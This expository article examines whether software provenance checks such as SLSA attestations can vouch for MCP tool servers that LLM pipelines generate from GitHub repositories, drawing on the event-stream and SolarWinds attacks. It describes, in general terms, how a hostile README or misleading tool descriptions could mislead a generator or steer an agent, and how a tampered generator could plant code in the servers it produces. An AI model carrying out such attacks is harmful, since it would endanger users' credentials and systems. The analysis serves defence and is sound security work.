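# Software provenance checks for agent tool servers generated from untrusted GitHub repositories

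## How a GitHub repository becomes a tool server for an agent

A software provenance check establishes, before anyone runs a program, where it came from and how it was produced. Companies and open-source projects adopted such checks for software that people write, review and release. Since 2025, researchers have published pipelines in which a language model reads a project on GitHub and writes a small program that lets AI agents call the project's functions. The project's maintainers did not ask for this program, and possibly nobody has read it, but it may still run on someone's own computer with access to that person's passwords. Whether the older checks can show that such a program is safe to run depends on how it is made and what goes into it.

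### Repositories, packages and signatures

A repository is a folder of source code and its history. Each saved change is a commit. The version-control software computes an identifier for each commit from its contents, so the identifier identifies one exact state of the whole project. Outsiders can propose a change through a pull request, which a maintainer accepts or refuses.

Most programmers use other people's code by installing packages rather than working directly from repositories. A package is a released bundle of code with a name and a version number. Programmers download packages from public services called registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Packages usually need other packages, called dependencies, which have dependencies of their own. For example, SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, needs mpmath, a library for high-precision arithmetic, so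 anyone who installs SymPy also runs mpmath. The installer fetches dependencies automatically, and few users look at the list of what it installs.

A hash is a short, fixed-length string computed from a file by a mathematical function. Changing a single character of the file gives an entirely different hash, and for SHA-256, a common hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. Comparing a file's current hash with one recorded earlier therefore shows whether the file has changed. *Codebase-Memory* (2026) describes a code-exploration tool that comes with SHA-256 hashes for 72 library files copied into it, so that a mismatch reveals tampering.

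Digital signatures help show who made a file, which a hash alone cannot do. The signer keeps a private key secret, publishes a matching public key, and uses the private key to compute a signature over the file's hash. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly those bytes. The signature does not show whether the signer was honest, had read the file, or still had sole control of the key.

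### MCP and tool servers

A language model by itself produces text. It can list the steps of a task, but the user has to carry them out one at a time (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). An agent is a model inside a program that lets it take such steps itself by calling tools. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that AI applications use to find and call outside tools. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in late 2024, and its governance passed to the Linux Foundation in December 2025, according to *CP-Agent* (2025). Before MCP, every AI application needed its own connector for every tool. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* compares the standard to USB-C, which replaces many plugs with one. When the MCP project released the current version in July 2026, it reported close to half a billion downloads a month across its main developer kits (Model Context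 Protocol, 2026).

A tool server is a program that offers functions to an agent, here through MCP. The application that connects to it, called the client, first requests a list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that specifies its arguments. When the model selects a tool, the client sends its name and arguments to the server. For example, a server made from SymPy might receive a call to `solve_equation` with the arguments `x**2 - 4` and `x`, and return -2 and 2.

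*Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) points out that installing a server automatically adds its tool names and descriptions to the agent's prompt, where the model reads them along with the rest of its context. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification calls tools "model-controlled", which means that the model may find and invoke them without a person choosing each call. The specification recommends keeping a human in the loop but lets client developers decide how.

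Tool servers often hold their users' credentials because the tools act on the user's behalf. A server that reads Slack messages, for example, needs a token for the Slack account. AlphaGenome, a model that predicts the effects of DNA variants, requires an access key. In *Paper2Agent* (2025), Miao, Davis and colleagues kept that key in a settings file in the project folder and told the agent where to find it. The security company Trail of Bits warned in *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) that much MCP software keeps long-term credentials in plain text, where a flaw in an unrelated program or an automatic cloud backup can expose them. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found that some server owners had pasted their own GitHub tokens into published configuration examples. An attacker who finds such a token can change the server's source code.

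Non-technical users may see none of this. In the example from *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, they think they are connecting an agent to Slack, but they are running untrusted code with their own credentials. A compromised server also has a wider effect than an ordinary compromised application because, as *MCP-38* (2026) notes, it affects every agent that connects to it.

People write most of these servers by hand, or at least release them under their own names. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual places to find them: an official MCP registry, npm, PyPI and GitHub itself. *A First Look* reports that 99.16% of servers have a public GitHub repository, and that the registries it studied let anyone publish and lack effective security scrutiny. *A Large-Scale Dataset of MCP Implementations on GitHub* (Toeppe, Barrak and Ksontini, 2026) covers 2,297 verified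 MCP projects, 1,962 of which act as servers. The median project had four contributors and had published one release. That is light maintenance compared with widely used software, but users can at least direct questions to a maintainer.

### Code2MCP, step by step

*Code2MCP* (2025) describes a pipeline that turns a GitHub repository into a working tool server, given only the repository's web address. The upstream repository is the original project, written by someone else. The wrapper is the new code, including tool descriptions, that connects the upstream functions to MCP. The generator is the pipeline that writes the wrapper, in this case a chain of seven software agents that pass their results along. The pipeline's developers tried it on projects including SymPy, a repository of 1,968 files.

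The download agent copies the repository into an isolated workspace. It copies whatever the project contains at that moment unless the user names a particular commit.

The environment agent then tries to set up what the code needs to run. It looks for files that list the project's dependencies and installs those dependencies in a separate Python environment. It is instructed to keep exact versions where the project gives them and otherwise to install the smallest set that works. It finishes with a quick check, called a smoke test, in which it tries to import the project's main package. Importing a Python package executes code in it, so the upstream code first runs before the analysis agent has looked at it.

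The analysis agent reads the file structure, the README and the comments that document individual functions. When possible, it also uses DeepWiki, an outside service that summarizes repositories. It then writes a report on which functions would make good tools, preferring documented functions with limited side effects. For SymPy, it chose twelve tools, including ones for solving equations, differentiation, integration, and Fourier and Laplace transforms.

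The generation agent uses that report to write the wrapper. The SymPy tool `solve_equation` is a very simple example. It converts the equation's text into a SymPy expression, calls SymPy's own solver to do all the mathematics, and returns the answer as text, along with a success flag and an error field.

Other tools follow their source less closely. ESM is a library of protein models from Facebook's research division, and the server that Code2MCP made from it offers a tool, `analyze_sequence`, that reports a protein's molecular weight, hydrophobicity and similar properties. The tool's published code never calls ESM. It gets these values from Biopython, a separate library, and if Biopython is missing, it returns an error message with an installation command that doesn't specify a version. A user who trusts the server because they trust ESM is relying on a function that a language model wrote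 using a different package.

Code2MCP then runs a loop called Run-Review-Fix. The run agent executes a test that the generation agent wrote. If the test fails, the review agent uses the error messages to identify a probable cause and draft a correction, and the generation agent rewrites the files. This repeats until the test passes or the attempts run out. In an early trial on a small calculator library, the wrapper failed because it looked for a file relative to the wrong folder. The review agent changed one import statement, and the repair took under 90 seconds with no human involved. The same agent writes both the server and its test, and a pass shows mainly that the server starts and responds.

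The last agent packages the result, writes documentation and opens a pull request offering the wrapper to the upstream project. The maintainers can then read the code, but the pipeline doesn't wait for their reply, and the server is ready to run even if they refuse the change or never see it. The file names below come from the first version of the paper.

| File | Purpose |
|---|---|
| `analysis.json` | The plan: which upstream functions to expose as tools |
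| `mcp_service.py` | The server itself, with tool names, descriptions and arguments |
| `adapter.py` | The code that links the server to the upstream functions |
| `test_mcp_basic.py` | The test that decides whether the loop ends |
| `README_MCP.md` | Instructions for installing and using the server |
| `workflow_summary.json` | A machine-readable record of the conversion |
| `diff_report.md` | Any edits to the upstream code, with the reason for each |

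Two of these files, the workflow summary and the diff report, resemble provenance because they record what the generator did and why. But the generator writes these accounts of its own work, and the paper describes no signature on them, so a reader cannot tell a true record from one that somebody edited later.

### How often the conversion works

Code2MCP reports results for 50 repositories, five from each of ten fields that range from biomedicine to econometrics. The environment could be built for 38 of them, and the generated server passed its basic test at the first attempt for 24. The repair loop recovered another 8, in 1.4 rounds on average, so 32 conversions (64%) succeeded in the end. Mathematics, astronomy and linguistics did best with four out of five each, and physics did worst with two.

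The most common main cause of the 18 failures was an environment that would not install, which accounted for five of them. In four others, including SciPy and Biopython, the generator misjudged how to call the library's functions. Three repositories were unsuitable for conversion into tools, and another three had bugs of their own. Most of the 18 repositories failed in more than one way, so the developers assigned 42 failure labels in total.

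A repository could count as successfully converted even if some of its tools did not work. SymPy counted with 10 of its 12 tools passing, and ESM with 14 of 16 after one round of repair. The per-repository figures for all 32 converted repositories add up to 302 tools, of which 271 passed. Registry entries or signatures that cover whole servers would also cover the 31 tools that did not pass, unless someone had removed them.

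The language model behind these results was a May 2024 version of gpt-4o. The rates are outdated and useful mostly for showing where the difficulties lay.

### Later generators

In March 2026, the same research group published a successor, *ToolRosella* (Di, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which adds a search step before the conversion. The user describes a task, and an agent searches GitHub, ranks up to 50 candidates mainly by popularity and selects one by how complete and relevant it looks. The person who ends up running the server may never have chosen the upstream repository, or heard of it. ToolRosella also checks that every function the wrapper imports exists upstream, which catches references to nonexistent functions, a typical error of language models.

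ToolRosella converted 41 of 122 repositories on the first pass and 75 (61.5%) after three rounds of repair. A repository counted as converted only if an agent could correctly call at least three of its tools. Human engineers with help from GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, converted 110, taking about 32 minutes per repository compared with ToolRosella's 7. The same model working alone, in a single pass with no chance to run and correct its code, converted 10. These results are not directly comparable with Code2MCP's because the repositories and success criteria were different. Of ToolRosella's 81 first-pass failures, 61 came from dependency and environment problems, with missing modules the largest group, and only a small share came from faulty code. *RepoLaunch* (2026) addresses the dependency and environment problems with an agent that builds repositories across programming languages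 and operating systems.

Paper2Agent starts from a scientific article and its accompanying code. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, installs the software, finds and runs the repository's tutorials, and turns their steps into tools. Miao and colleagues then compare each tool's output with the results in those tutorials and drop any tool that keeps failing, a check that sets Paper2Agent apart. For AlphaGenome, the pipeline produced 22 tools in about three hours on a laptop. An agent with those tools correctly answered all 15 questions drawn from the tutorials and all 15 new ones, while Claude Code with plain access to the repository got 9 and 12 right, respectively. The tutorial results are better evidence than tests the generator writes itself, because they come from people who knew what the code should do. However, these tests measure only accuracy, and none of the inputs were chosen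 to cause trouble.

Some generators also update existing servers. *DeltaMCP* (2026) starts from a formal description of a web service instead of a repository. When that description changes, a fine-tuned model rewrites the affected tools and patches them into the existing server. The patched server keeps its name and purpose, but part of its code is new and, like the code it replaces, has no human author. Any judgement about the previous version therefore has to be made again for the new one.

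### What the developers guarded against

Code2MCP has a short threat model, which is an account of the attacks a system should withstand. Code2MCP converts repositories in isolated workers, and network access is off by default while the generator validates its output. Its evaluation did not include adversarial repositories, whose owners have planted something to harm the user or mislead the generator.

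These measures protect the machine that converts the repository. The finished server runs elsewhere without that isolation, usually beside an agent and often with credentials. The instructions for the converting agents set further limits, such as keeping file access within the workspace and adding no new network calls when repairing code. However, a model can fail to follow these instructions, and a wrapper that violated them would still pass the basic test.

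The more serious gap is that the evaluation did not test adversarial repositories. All 50 projects were included as useful libraries, many of them widely used, so the results only show how the generator handles benign code that is hard to install. The README is part of the problem, because the analysis agent reads it for guidance, and in a hostile repository the attacker has written it.

Di and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in ToolRosella. They write that their approach moves the trust boundary from a fixed set of checked tools to outside code that has "not been individually reviewed for deployment-time behavior". A tool that passes every test may still open files it should not, run unsafe commands or use up a shared computer's resources. They propose safeguards, including restricted folders, containers and user confirmation for high-impact calls, but say they have not systematically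 evaluated the risks.

### Whom and what the user trusts

Anyone who runs a generated tool server relies on at least five things:

1. The upstream code, at the commit that the generator happened to copy. For SymPy this is the work of a large and long-established project. For a repository that a search agent picked by its star count it could be anybody's.
2. The dependencies of that code, and any that the wrapper adds, as the ESM server shows with Biopython.
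3. The generator and its language model, along with outside services such as DeepWiki that feed it. A flaw here can recur in every server the generator produces.
4. The wrapper, which is new code for each conversion. It has no earlier releases, no bug reports and no users whose experience might count in its favour.
5. The tool descriptions. They do not execute, so a scanner that looks for dangerous code may pass over them, yet they steer what the agent does.

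A hand-written server also has upstream code, dependencies, a wrapper and descriptions, but a person put them together and released them, and could in principle answer for the choices. With a generated server, the upstream maintainers answer at most for their own code, the generator's developers have never seen this wrapper, and the user who generated it may not be able to read it.

### Origin, integrity and behaviour

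Vetting means deciding whether a tool server may run with given permissions. It involves three questions, each requiring a different kind of evidence.

One question is where the server came from, including its source repository and commit, the generator and model that produced it, and its dependencies. For the SymPy server, a full answer would name the SymPy commit, the Code2MCP version, the model gpt-4o and the machine that ran the conversion. An attestation is a signed statement about a piece of software. Engineers call an attestation provenance when it records where, from what and by what process someone built the software. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is the best-known specification for such records.

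Another question is integrity, or whether the files about to run are the same ones that this process produced. Hashes and signatures are a good way to check this. If somebody replaces `adapter.py` after the conversion, its hash changes, and a client that compares the new hash with a signed original will detect the change.

The remaining question is what the server does when an agent calls it, and whether that is acceptable given what the server can reach. Verifying the server's origin and integrity does not answer this. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a classification of MCP defences, assigns authenticity, integrity and traceability to the supply-chain layer, and observes that once a malicious component has got through that layer, the layers below may execute it correctly and still produce unsafe results. *MCPGuard* (2025) finds the same weakness in tool descriptions. Signatures and hash checks can validate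 code, but a model acts on what a description means, and a hash does not show whether the description is true.

The ESM server shows how easily the three can diverge, even without an attacker. Its structure-prediction tool is described as working offline with no external service, and a code comment repeats that it makes no network calls, but the wrapper does not block connections. Whether the tool stays offline depends on what ESM's own loading function does when the model's files are not already on the computer. Even if a provenance record correctly named the commit, the generator and the model, and every hash matched, a user would still have to read the upstream code or watch the tool run to find out.

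Behaviour also depends on which other servers are in the session. In a March 2026 post on tool annotations, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers treat risk as a property of the whole session, because users routinely combine tools from several servers. A SymPy server that can access only the equations it receives offers little opportunity for misuse. If the same files, with the same provenance, are used in a session where the agent can also read private mail and run shell commands, a misleading tool description could do much more harm.

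## The event-stream and SolarWinds attacks and the defences that followed

Malicious code can reach people who did nothing careless, as happened in two attacks on ordinary software. In 2018, a stranger became the maintainer of event-stream, a popular npm package, and added a dependency that stole cryptocurrency. In December 2020, the network-software company SolarWinds announced that intruders had changed its main product while the company's own computers were building it. The SLSA specification cites both as examples of supply-chain attacks. One attack used a dependency and the other changed the software during the build, so a check that stops one can miss the other.

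### How event-stream changed hands

Event-stream is a JavaScript module for processing data as it arrives. Dominic Tarr wrote it for fun and maintained it without pay. By 2018 he no longer used it, but it had over two million downloads a week, according to iTnews' *Unknown dev gets rights to popular module, adds crypto stealer*. A user called right9ctrl emailed him and offered to take over. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *The event-stream vulnerability* adds that right9ctrl had first earned Tarr's trust by making several useful contributions. Tarr handed over the project, including the right to publish new versions.

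Tarr explained his decision to give right9ctrl publishing rights in *statement on event-stream compromise* (dominictarr, 2018). Developers had shared these rights with contributors since the early days of npm, and right9ctrl had looked like "someone who was actually trying to help me". A popular package brings its maintainer a lot of responsibility and no income, so a maintainer who has lost interest has little reason to refuse an offer of help. Tarr suggested that users should either pay maintainers or help maintain the packages they depend on. The attacker did not need to steal a password, and the npm registry had no grounds to reject right9ctrl's releases, because the account had the right to publish them.

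right9ctrl released event-stream 3.3.6 on 9 September 2018, according to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018), or on 4 September, according to the CNCF account. This version loaded malicious code from a new dependency called flatmap-stream. A week later, according to Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting flatmap-stream package, versions*, right9ctrl removed the dependency and released version 4.0.0. After that, anyone who checked the newest version found nothing wrong, but projects that accepted only 3.x releases could still install 3.3.6.

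The code targeted the developers of Copay, a Bitcoin wallet app, and did nothing on anyone else's computer. When a Copay developer built a release, the code altered the app to look for accounts holding more than 100 bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash and send their details and private keys to the attacker. Copay's developers first said that no affected version had reached the public, but later confirmed to npm that versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0 contained the code.

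CNCF estimates that over 12 million downloads included the malicious code. This figure seems to be event-stream's 1.5 million weekly downloads multiplied by about eight weeks, in which case it also includes downloads of safe versions. Hardly any of the people who received the malicious version, 3.3.6, were developing Copay.

The attack was discovered partly by luck. The attacker had used an outdated function, which triggered a warning in nodemon, another developer tool that depended on event-stream. On 20 November, a developer named Ayrton Sparling raised the problem on event-stream's GitHub page. npm says it was notified on the morning of 26 November, when it removed flatmap-stream and event-stream 3.3.6 from the registry and took control of event-stream. The malicious version had been available for eleven weeks.

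### How intruders altered SolarWinds' builds

SolarWinds sells Orion, a platform for monitoring computer networks. Krebs on Security (2020) reported that many US federal agencies and Fortune 500 companies used it. The company's programmers kept Orion's source code in a repository, and an automated build environment compiled it into the program that customers installed. The intruders worked inside the build environment and did not change the repository.

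CrowdStrike, a security company that helped with the investigation, describes in *SUNSPOT* a hidden program that the attackers had put on one of SolarWinds' build servers. The program waited for an Orion build to start, replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, and restored the original when the build was over. Its creators took care that the altered builds did not fail, since a failed build would have prompted SolarWinds' developers to look for the cause.

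A reviewer could have read every line in SolarWinds' repository and found only the company's own code. SolarWinds told US financial regulators in a filing that the malicious code was not in the repository, and Board Cybersecurity's *2020-12-14 SolarWinds Corp Cybersecurity Incident* (2020) reproduces that filing. Signing the finished product would not have helped either, because the company would have signed the altered file.

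SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* dates the intruders' first test to the October 2019 version of Orion, which contained changes that seemed meant to find out whether they could insert code. They began inserting the backdoor on 20 February 2020, and the affected updates came out between March and June. In June they removed their malware from the build environment. SolarWinds learned of the attack on 12 December 2020 and announced it the next day. Two customers had earlier reported problems that the company now thinks may have been related. It had investigated the first with the customer and two outside security companies, but they had not found the backdoor.

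About five months after the announcement, SolarWinds reported that the intruders had been in its systems for at least nine months before the October 2019 test, so since about January 2019. It also corrected a common misreading of its figures, explaining that up to 18,000 customers had downloaded an affected version but that it estimated the intruders had hacked fewer than 100. Some customers never installed the update, and others ran it on servers without internet access, where the backdoor could not contact its operators. SolarWinds based the estimate on a sample of network records and had an obvious interest in a low number, although it says the estimate agrees with those of the US government.

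### Which defence answers which attack

An attacker became the trusted producer of event-stream. SolarWinds remained an honest producer, but attackers altered its build. Common defences that help against one of these attacks therefore don't always help against the other.

| Defence | event-stream | SolarWinds |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the source repository | Shows the new dependency, but not the code hidden in its published package | Shows nothing, because the repository was clean |
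| Staying on an older version | Keeps out 3.3.6 | Keeps out the altered updates, along with any genuine fixes in them |
| Accepting only packages that a trusted service built from public source | Keeps out the altered flatmap-stream | Does not help if intruders control that service |
| Hardening the build machine | Does not help, because the attacker had genuine publishing rights | Makes the intrusion harder |
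| Comparing independent builds | Exposes the mismatch with GitHub | Exposes the altered file, unless the intruders control every build |

SolarWinds adopted the last two. It tightened access to its systems and began building its software in three separate environments, each with different credentials, and comparing the results. Intruders would have to make the same change in all three without anyone noticing.

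Provenance alone is weaker against this kind of attack than people sometimes assume. Intruders who control a build machine may be able to make it sign a record that names the correct repository and commit while the product contains something else. The SLSA specification's entry on SolarWinds says that the stricter requirements at higher build levels make it harder to forge provenance and to stay inside the build platform. It does not claim that SLSA would have stopped the attack, and the intruders had more than a year to work on such obstacles.

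Orion also differs from event-stream in that its source code is not public, so customers could not have compared the product with its source. For closed-source commercial software, SLSA falls back on the vendor's own claims and suggests that customers ask for credible evidence or certification by an outside auditor.

### From the 2021 executive order to SLSA 1.2

The US government responded first, with an executive order of 12 May 2021 to improve the nation's cybersecurity, including the security of software that federal agencies buy. Five weeks later, Google proposed SLSA in *Introducing SLSA, an End-to-End Framework for Supply Chain Integrity* (2021), arguing that fixes existed for particular weaknesses but no framework covered the whole path from source code to published package. In a submission to NIST, the US standards agency, Google said that SLSA was based on an internal system, mandatory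 for all of its production software, that it had used for more than eight years.

The first stable version, SLSA 1.0, came out in April 2023, almost two years after the preview (SLSA, 2023). It covered only builds, whereas the early draft had also touched on how projects manage their source code, as SLSA (2025) acknowledged when it presented a candidate for version 1.2. The final version 1.2, released in November 2025, added a Source Track, a set of levels for how a project writes, reviews and stores its code (SLSA, 2025). For about two and a half years, the stable specification therefore had levels for attacks like the one on SolarWinds but none for a bad change that a maintainer commits in the open.

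The executive order also led the White House budget office to instruct agencies, in September 2022, to collect a form from each software supplier attesting that it followed certain secure development practices. The government approved a standard version of this form in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*. Both the form and SLSA provenance are called attestations, but the form describes how a company works in general, while SLSA provenance describes how a build service made one particular artifact.

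The budget office's director rescinded the requirement on 23 January 2026. Vought (2026), in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, called the process "unproven and burdensome" and left each agency to set its own policy. Agencies may still use the form. The Trump administration had already dropped a plan to write the form into federal procurement rules, and Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) notes that many in the industry had seen this as a sign that the requirement would be rescinded.

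Some of the industry disagreed with the reasons given. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner wrote on behalf of SAFECode, an industry association for software security, that it had not found the attestation form especially burdensome. SAFECode's main complaint was that the form covered too few of the practices NIST recommends.

Vought's memo also lets agencies require a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components in a product. *CISA Updates SBOM Minimum Elements, Replacing 2021 NTIA Guidance* (Smith, 2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a new baseline for these lists in July 2026, replacing guidance from 2021. The SLSA specification compares an SBOM to the ingredient label on food, and SLSA itself to the hygiene rules and tamper-proof seals that make the label believable.

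These government measures would have done little to secure generated tool servers, even while the form was compulsory. They apply to companies that sell products to customers who can demand paperwork, but someone who runs Code2MCP on a repository and connects the result to an agent has no supplier to ask for it.

### Would SLSA have stopped the event-stream attack?

SLSA 1.2 claims that the event-stream attack would have been prevented if everyone had applied SLSA to all dependencies, because the provenance would have shown either that no proper build service had built the package or that the package did not match its source.

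The flatmap-stream files on GitHub looked harmless. According to the CNCF account, the extra code was only in the package on npm, which did not require the two to match. A trusted build service working from the GitHub repository would have produced the harmless version, so the attacker would have had to upload the malicious version some other way, without valid provenance. If Copay's developers had used an installer that required provenance from such a service, it would have refused the malicious version.

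However, the check has to cover every dependency. SLSA rates a package separately from its dependencies, so event-stream 3.3.6 could have had perfect provenance. Its legitimate maintainer released it, and its source listed flatmap-stream as a dependency. Anyone who checked only event-stream would still have installed the malware, and would have been more confident that the package was safe.

The installer also has to refuse packages whose provenance is missing or weak. Trail of Bits' *Securing the software supply chain with the SLSA framework* describes an attacker who steals the upload password of a project that normally publishes strong provenance, then uploads a release with weak, unsigned provenance. Users are protected only if their tools reject the release because its provenance is weaker than before. Comparison with earlier releases would have helped little with flatmap-stream, because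 the attacker had created the package for the attack.

If the attacker had committed the malicious code to GitHub, the build service would have built the package from the public repository and signed a true statement saying so. The package would have matched its source, and every check would have passed. The specification excludes this case, as it "does not address organizations that intentionally produce malicious software". Trail of Bits' design for provenance on PyPI has a similar limit, since an attacker can still get in by compromising the package's source code.

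SLSA lists event-stream as a dependency threat, in which somebody published a package that differed from its source, while CNCF calls it a malicious maintainer exploit. Both descriptions are accurate, but SLSA's remedy applies only to the mismatch, which a malicious maintainer could have avoided.

The attacker would have lost some secrecy by committing the code openly. According to the specification, SLSA can make malicious behaviour easier to discover by forcing it into public source code, and more people read code on GitHub than unpack the files that npm delivers. Even so, there is little reason to think the code would have been discovered quickly. The attacker had encrypted the important part and disguised it as test data, so a reader on GitHub would have seen a meaningless block of text in a test file. The published package was also open to inspection for the whole eleven weeks, and it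 was discovered through a warning message.

Review by a second person is the obvious next defence, and SLSA suggests it for a case in which a contractor slipped a malicious change into a cryptocurrency project. It works if the reviewer is honest and independent, but right9ctrl ran event-stream after Tarr had lost interest, and nobody else was in a position to object. The risk remains. The 2024 backdoor in the compression software xz also came from a maintainer who had gained the project's trust, and some malicious releases in 2026 carried valid provenance.

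### A stranger's code without a handover

Before anyone ran the malicious code, right9ctrl had to make useful contributions, write to Tarr and rely on his willingness to let go of the project. An attacker who targets a generator can skip these steps, because the generator will convert a repository whose owner has never earned anybody's trust. ToolRosella's ranking by popularity would not help against an attack like the one on event-stream, because a project does not lose its popularity when it changes hands.

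Generators that start from the source on GitHub still install dependencies from a registry, so they can receive malicious code even when the GitHub files are harmless, as they were in the event-stream case. In October 2018, a generator for JavaScript projects could have converted a library that relied on event-stream 3.x. It would have copied clean code from GitHub, but when it installed the library's dependencies, as Code2MCP does for Python, it could have received event-stream 3.3.6 and the malicious flatmap-stream with it.

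The generator's tests would have passed, too, because the malicious code did nothing outside Copay's build. Even Paper2Agent's comparison with tutorial results would have missed it, because the library would still have given accurate results. Most customers who downloaded the SolarWinds backdoor likewise saw no sign of an attack. Targeted malware is made to behave normally on machines it isn't aimed at, including the one where the generator runs its tests.

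Cleaning up would also have been harder for someone whose agent had chosen the repository than for a programmer who had installed event-stream. npm advised its users to update event-stream and to run a command that checks a project for known malicious dependencies, but the agent's user might not have known that the server had dependencies at all.

### A new build step that could be altered

SolarWinds' build environment compiled code that the company's programmers had written. A generator adds an earlier step, in which a language model writes new code. Intruders who could change the generator's instructions, its model or the machine it runs on would be in much the same position as the SolarWinds intruders. They could affect every server the generator produced without leaving a trace in the upstream repositories.

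Malicious code in a Code2MCP wrapper would in one way be easier to detect than the SolarWinds backdoor, because Code2MCP leaves the wrapper on disk as ordinary Python, which a reviewer can read. At SolarWinds, the altered source file existed only during the build, and afterwards only the compiled product contained the backdoor.

A reviewer has no reference copy to compare a generated wrapper with. SolarWinds can check three builds against each other because the same source code should produce the same output. A language model may write a different wrapper each time, even when nobody has interfered, so a difference between two runs is not evidence of tampering. An extra network request in one wrapper could come from an attacker or from ordinary variation in the model's output.

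Generated code also undermines one of SLSA's guiding principles, which is to trust a small number of platforms and automatically verify their many products. An engineer studies a build platform once, and software can then accept whatever that platform signs. This is efficient because an ordinary build should add nothing of its own. According to the specification, SLSA gives people more reason to assume that a review of the source code still applies to the finished program.

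A generated wrapper may have had no such review, even if the upstream project has had years of careful scrutiny, and using an honest generator on a well-protected platform does not change that. SLSA defines source integrity partly by whether the code represents "the intent of the producer", and it is hard to say whose intent that is for a wrapper. The person who started the conversion wanted working tools and probably had no opinion about individual lines. For example, provenance for the ESM server could correctly name Facebook's repository as the input even though one of the server's tools never calls ESM.

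## What a SLSA provenance attestation states and how it is checked

A SLSA provenance attestation is a signed record of one build. It identifies the finished software by its hash and lists the service that ran the build, the instructions that service received and at least some of the inputs. An installer can compare the record with expected values and refuse software that does not match. These values are usually obvious for a package that people write and release, because it should come from its project's own repository, but somebody has to decide what they should be for a generated tool server before the installer can check it.

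### The build model

SLSA 1.2 treats a build as a job on a shared service called the build platform. A common example is GitHub Actions, which runs automated jobs, called workflows, for GitHub projects. A tenant is anyone who builds something on the platform, and the model assumes that tenants may be dishonest. The control plane is the part of the platform that starts each job. From Build Level 2 up, it also writes and signs the provenance, so tenants must not be able to tamper with the control plane.

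The tenant starts a build by supplying external parameters, such as a repository address and the branch to build. The control plane reads them, fetches the first inputs and sets up the build environment. The build then runs the steps the tenant defined, which may include downloading more files, and produces its outputs. Finally, the control plane writes the provenance.

In this model, every file the build fetches is a dependency, including the source code. If a tenant asks for the main branch of a repository, the repository's address and the word "main" are external parameters, while the commit that main pointed to at that moment is a dependency. SLSA's provenance format has separate fields for external parameters, dependencies, the build platform, and the build type, which defines how to read the parameters. An optional field holds internal parameters, which the platform sets and users need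 not check.

At Level 3, the list of external parameters must be complete, but the list of dependencies is "best effort" at every level, so a platform can omit some dependencies and still comply.

### What each Build Level adds

| Build Level | What it demands | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | The platform automatically writes provenance, which may be incomplete and unsigned | Mistakes, such as a release built from a commit that is not in the official repository |
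| 2 | A hosted platform, rather than somebody's own computer, runs the build and signs the provenance | Changes to the software or its provenance after the build |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key out of their reach | Changes during the build by other tenants or by people with stolen credentials |

Level 1 provenance helps people find mistakes, but anybody can forge it. At Level 2, forging it requires a deliberate attack, though that attack may be easy. According to SLSA, this should deter people with something to lose, such as employees who could be fired.

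Level 3 requires a fresh environment for every build to prevent builds on the same platform from interfering with each other. If two tenants' builds shared a machine, one could replace the other's source files, and the victim's provenance would still list the original files and have a valid signature. Level 3 does not protect against the platform's own administrators, so users still have to decide which platforms they trust.

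### How in-toto and Sigstore carry the record

With a plain signature, the signer and the reader have to agree separately on what it means, for example "we built this" or "we tested this". An attestation states the meaning explicitly.

SLSA recommends the format of in-toto, an open framework for describing the steps of a software supply chain. An attestation in this format has three layers. The innermost layer, the predicate, contains the claims, which for SLSA are the provenance fields. The next layer, the statement, ties those claims to a subject, identified by the hashes of the software they describe. The outermost layer, the envelope, holds the statement and its signature. In-toto leaves the content of the claims open, so the same format can also carry a list of components or scan results. SLSA specifies what a build record must contain.

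Someone must also protect the signing key, and a key that stays valid for years can be stolen at any point in that time. Sigstore, a free signing service, replaces such keys with certificates that expire quickly. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes how this works for npm and PyPI packages. GitHub vouches for the identity of a running workflow, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate for that identity. The certificate identifies the repository, the workflow file and the branch or tag. Sigstore also records signatures in a public log, where others can look for unauthorized ones. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), Sigstore greatly reduces the work of managing keys.

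In this arrangement, a workflow signs the attestation rather than a person. Someone who steals only a maintainer's npm password can upload a package but cannot get a certificate for the project's workflow.

### Checking the record against expectations

A verifier, which may be a registry or a program on the user's computer, first checks that the hash in the statement matches the software. It then checks that the signature comes from a platform it trusts. Its list of trusted platforms also specifies which signer may sign for each one. For example, GitHub can sign for GitHub Actions but not for Google Cloud Build.

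These checks show that the record is genuine. The verifier must still compare the record with its expectations, which SLSA defines as the values a package's provenance should have. These expectations cover at least the build platform, the official source repository, the build type and the external parameters. The verifier should also reject parameters it does not recognize. It can optionally repeat the process for each dependency.

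Comparing the repository listed in the provenance with the expected one matters because anyone can get genuine provenance. An attacker can open a GitHub account, build malicious code with GitHub Actions and receive a valid signature. The provenance will correctly list the attacker's repository, so a verifier will reject it only if configured to expect a different one.

Santos-Grueiro's study shows how attackers could get past a tool that skips this comparison. The package installer pnpm has an optional policy that refuses a release if it has weaker evidence of origin than an earlier release of the same package. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 41 malicious releases from 12 incidents in which attackers used stolen credentials. The policy would have flagged 17 of them. With the access they already had, the attackers could have added evidence to get 15 of those 17 past the policy. For 13, provenance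 from a repository of their own would have been enough, because pnpm checks whether provenance exists but not which repository it lists.

SLSA suggests three sources for expectations. The producer can publish them through a channel that attackers cannot easily change. Alternatively, the package's name can be the address of its repository, as in the Go programming language. The verifier can also use trust on first use, accepting the first version it sees and raising an alert if the provenance of a later version differs.

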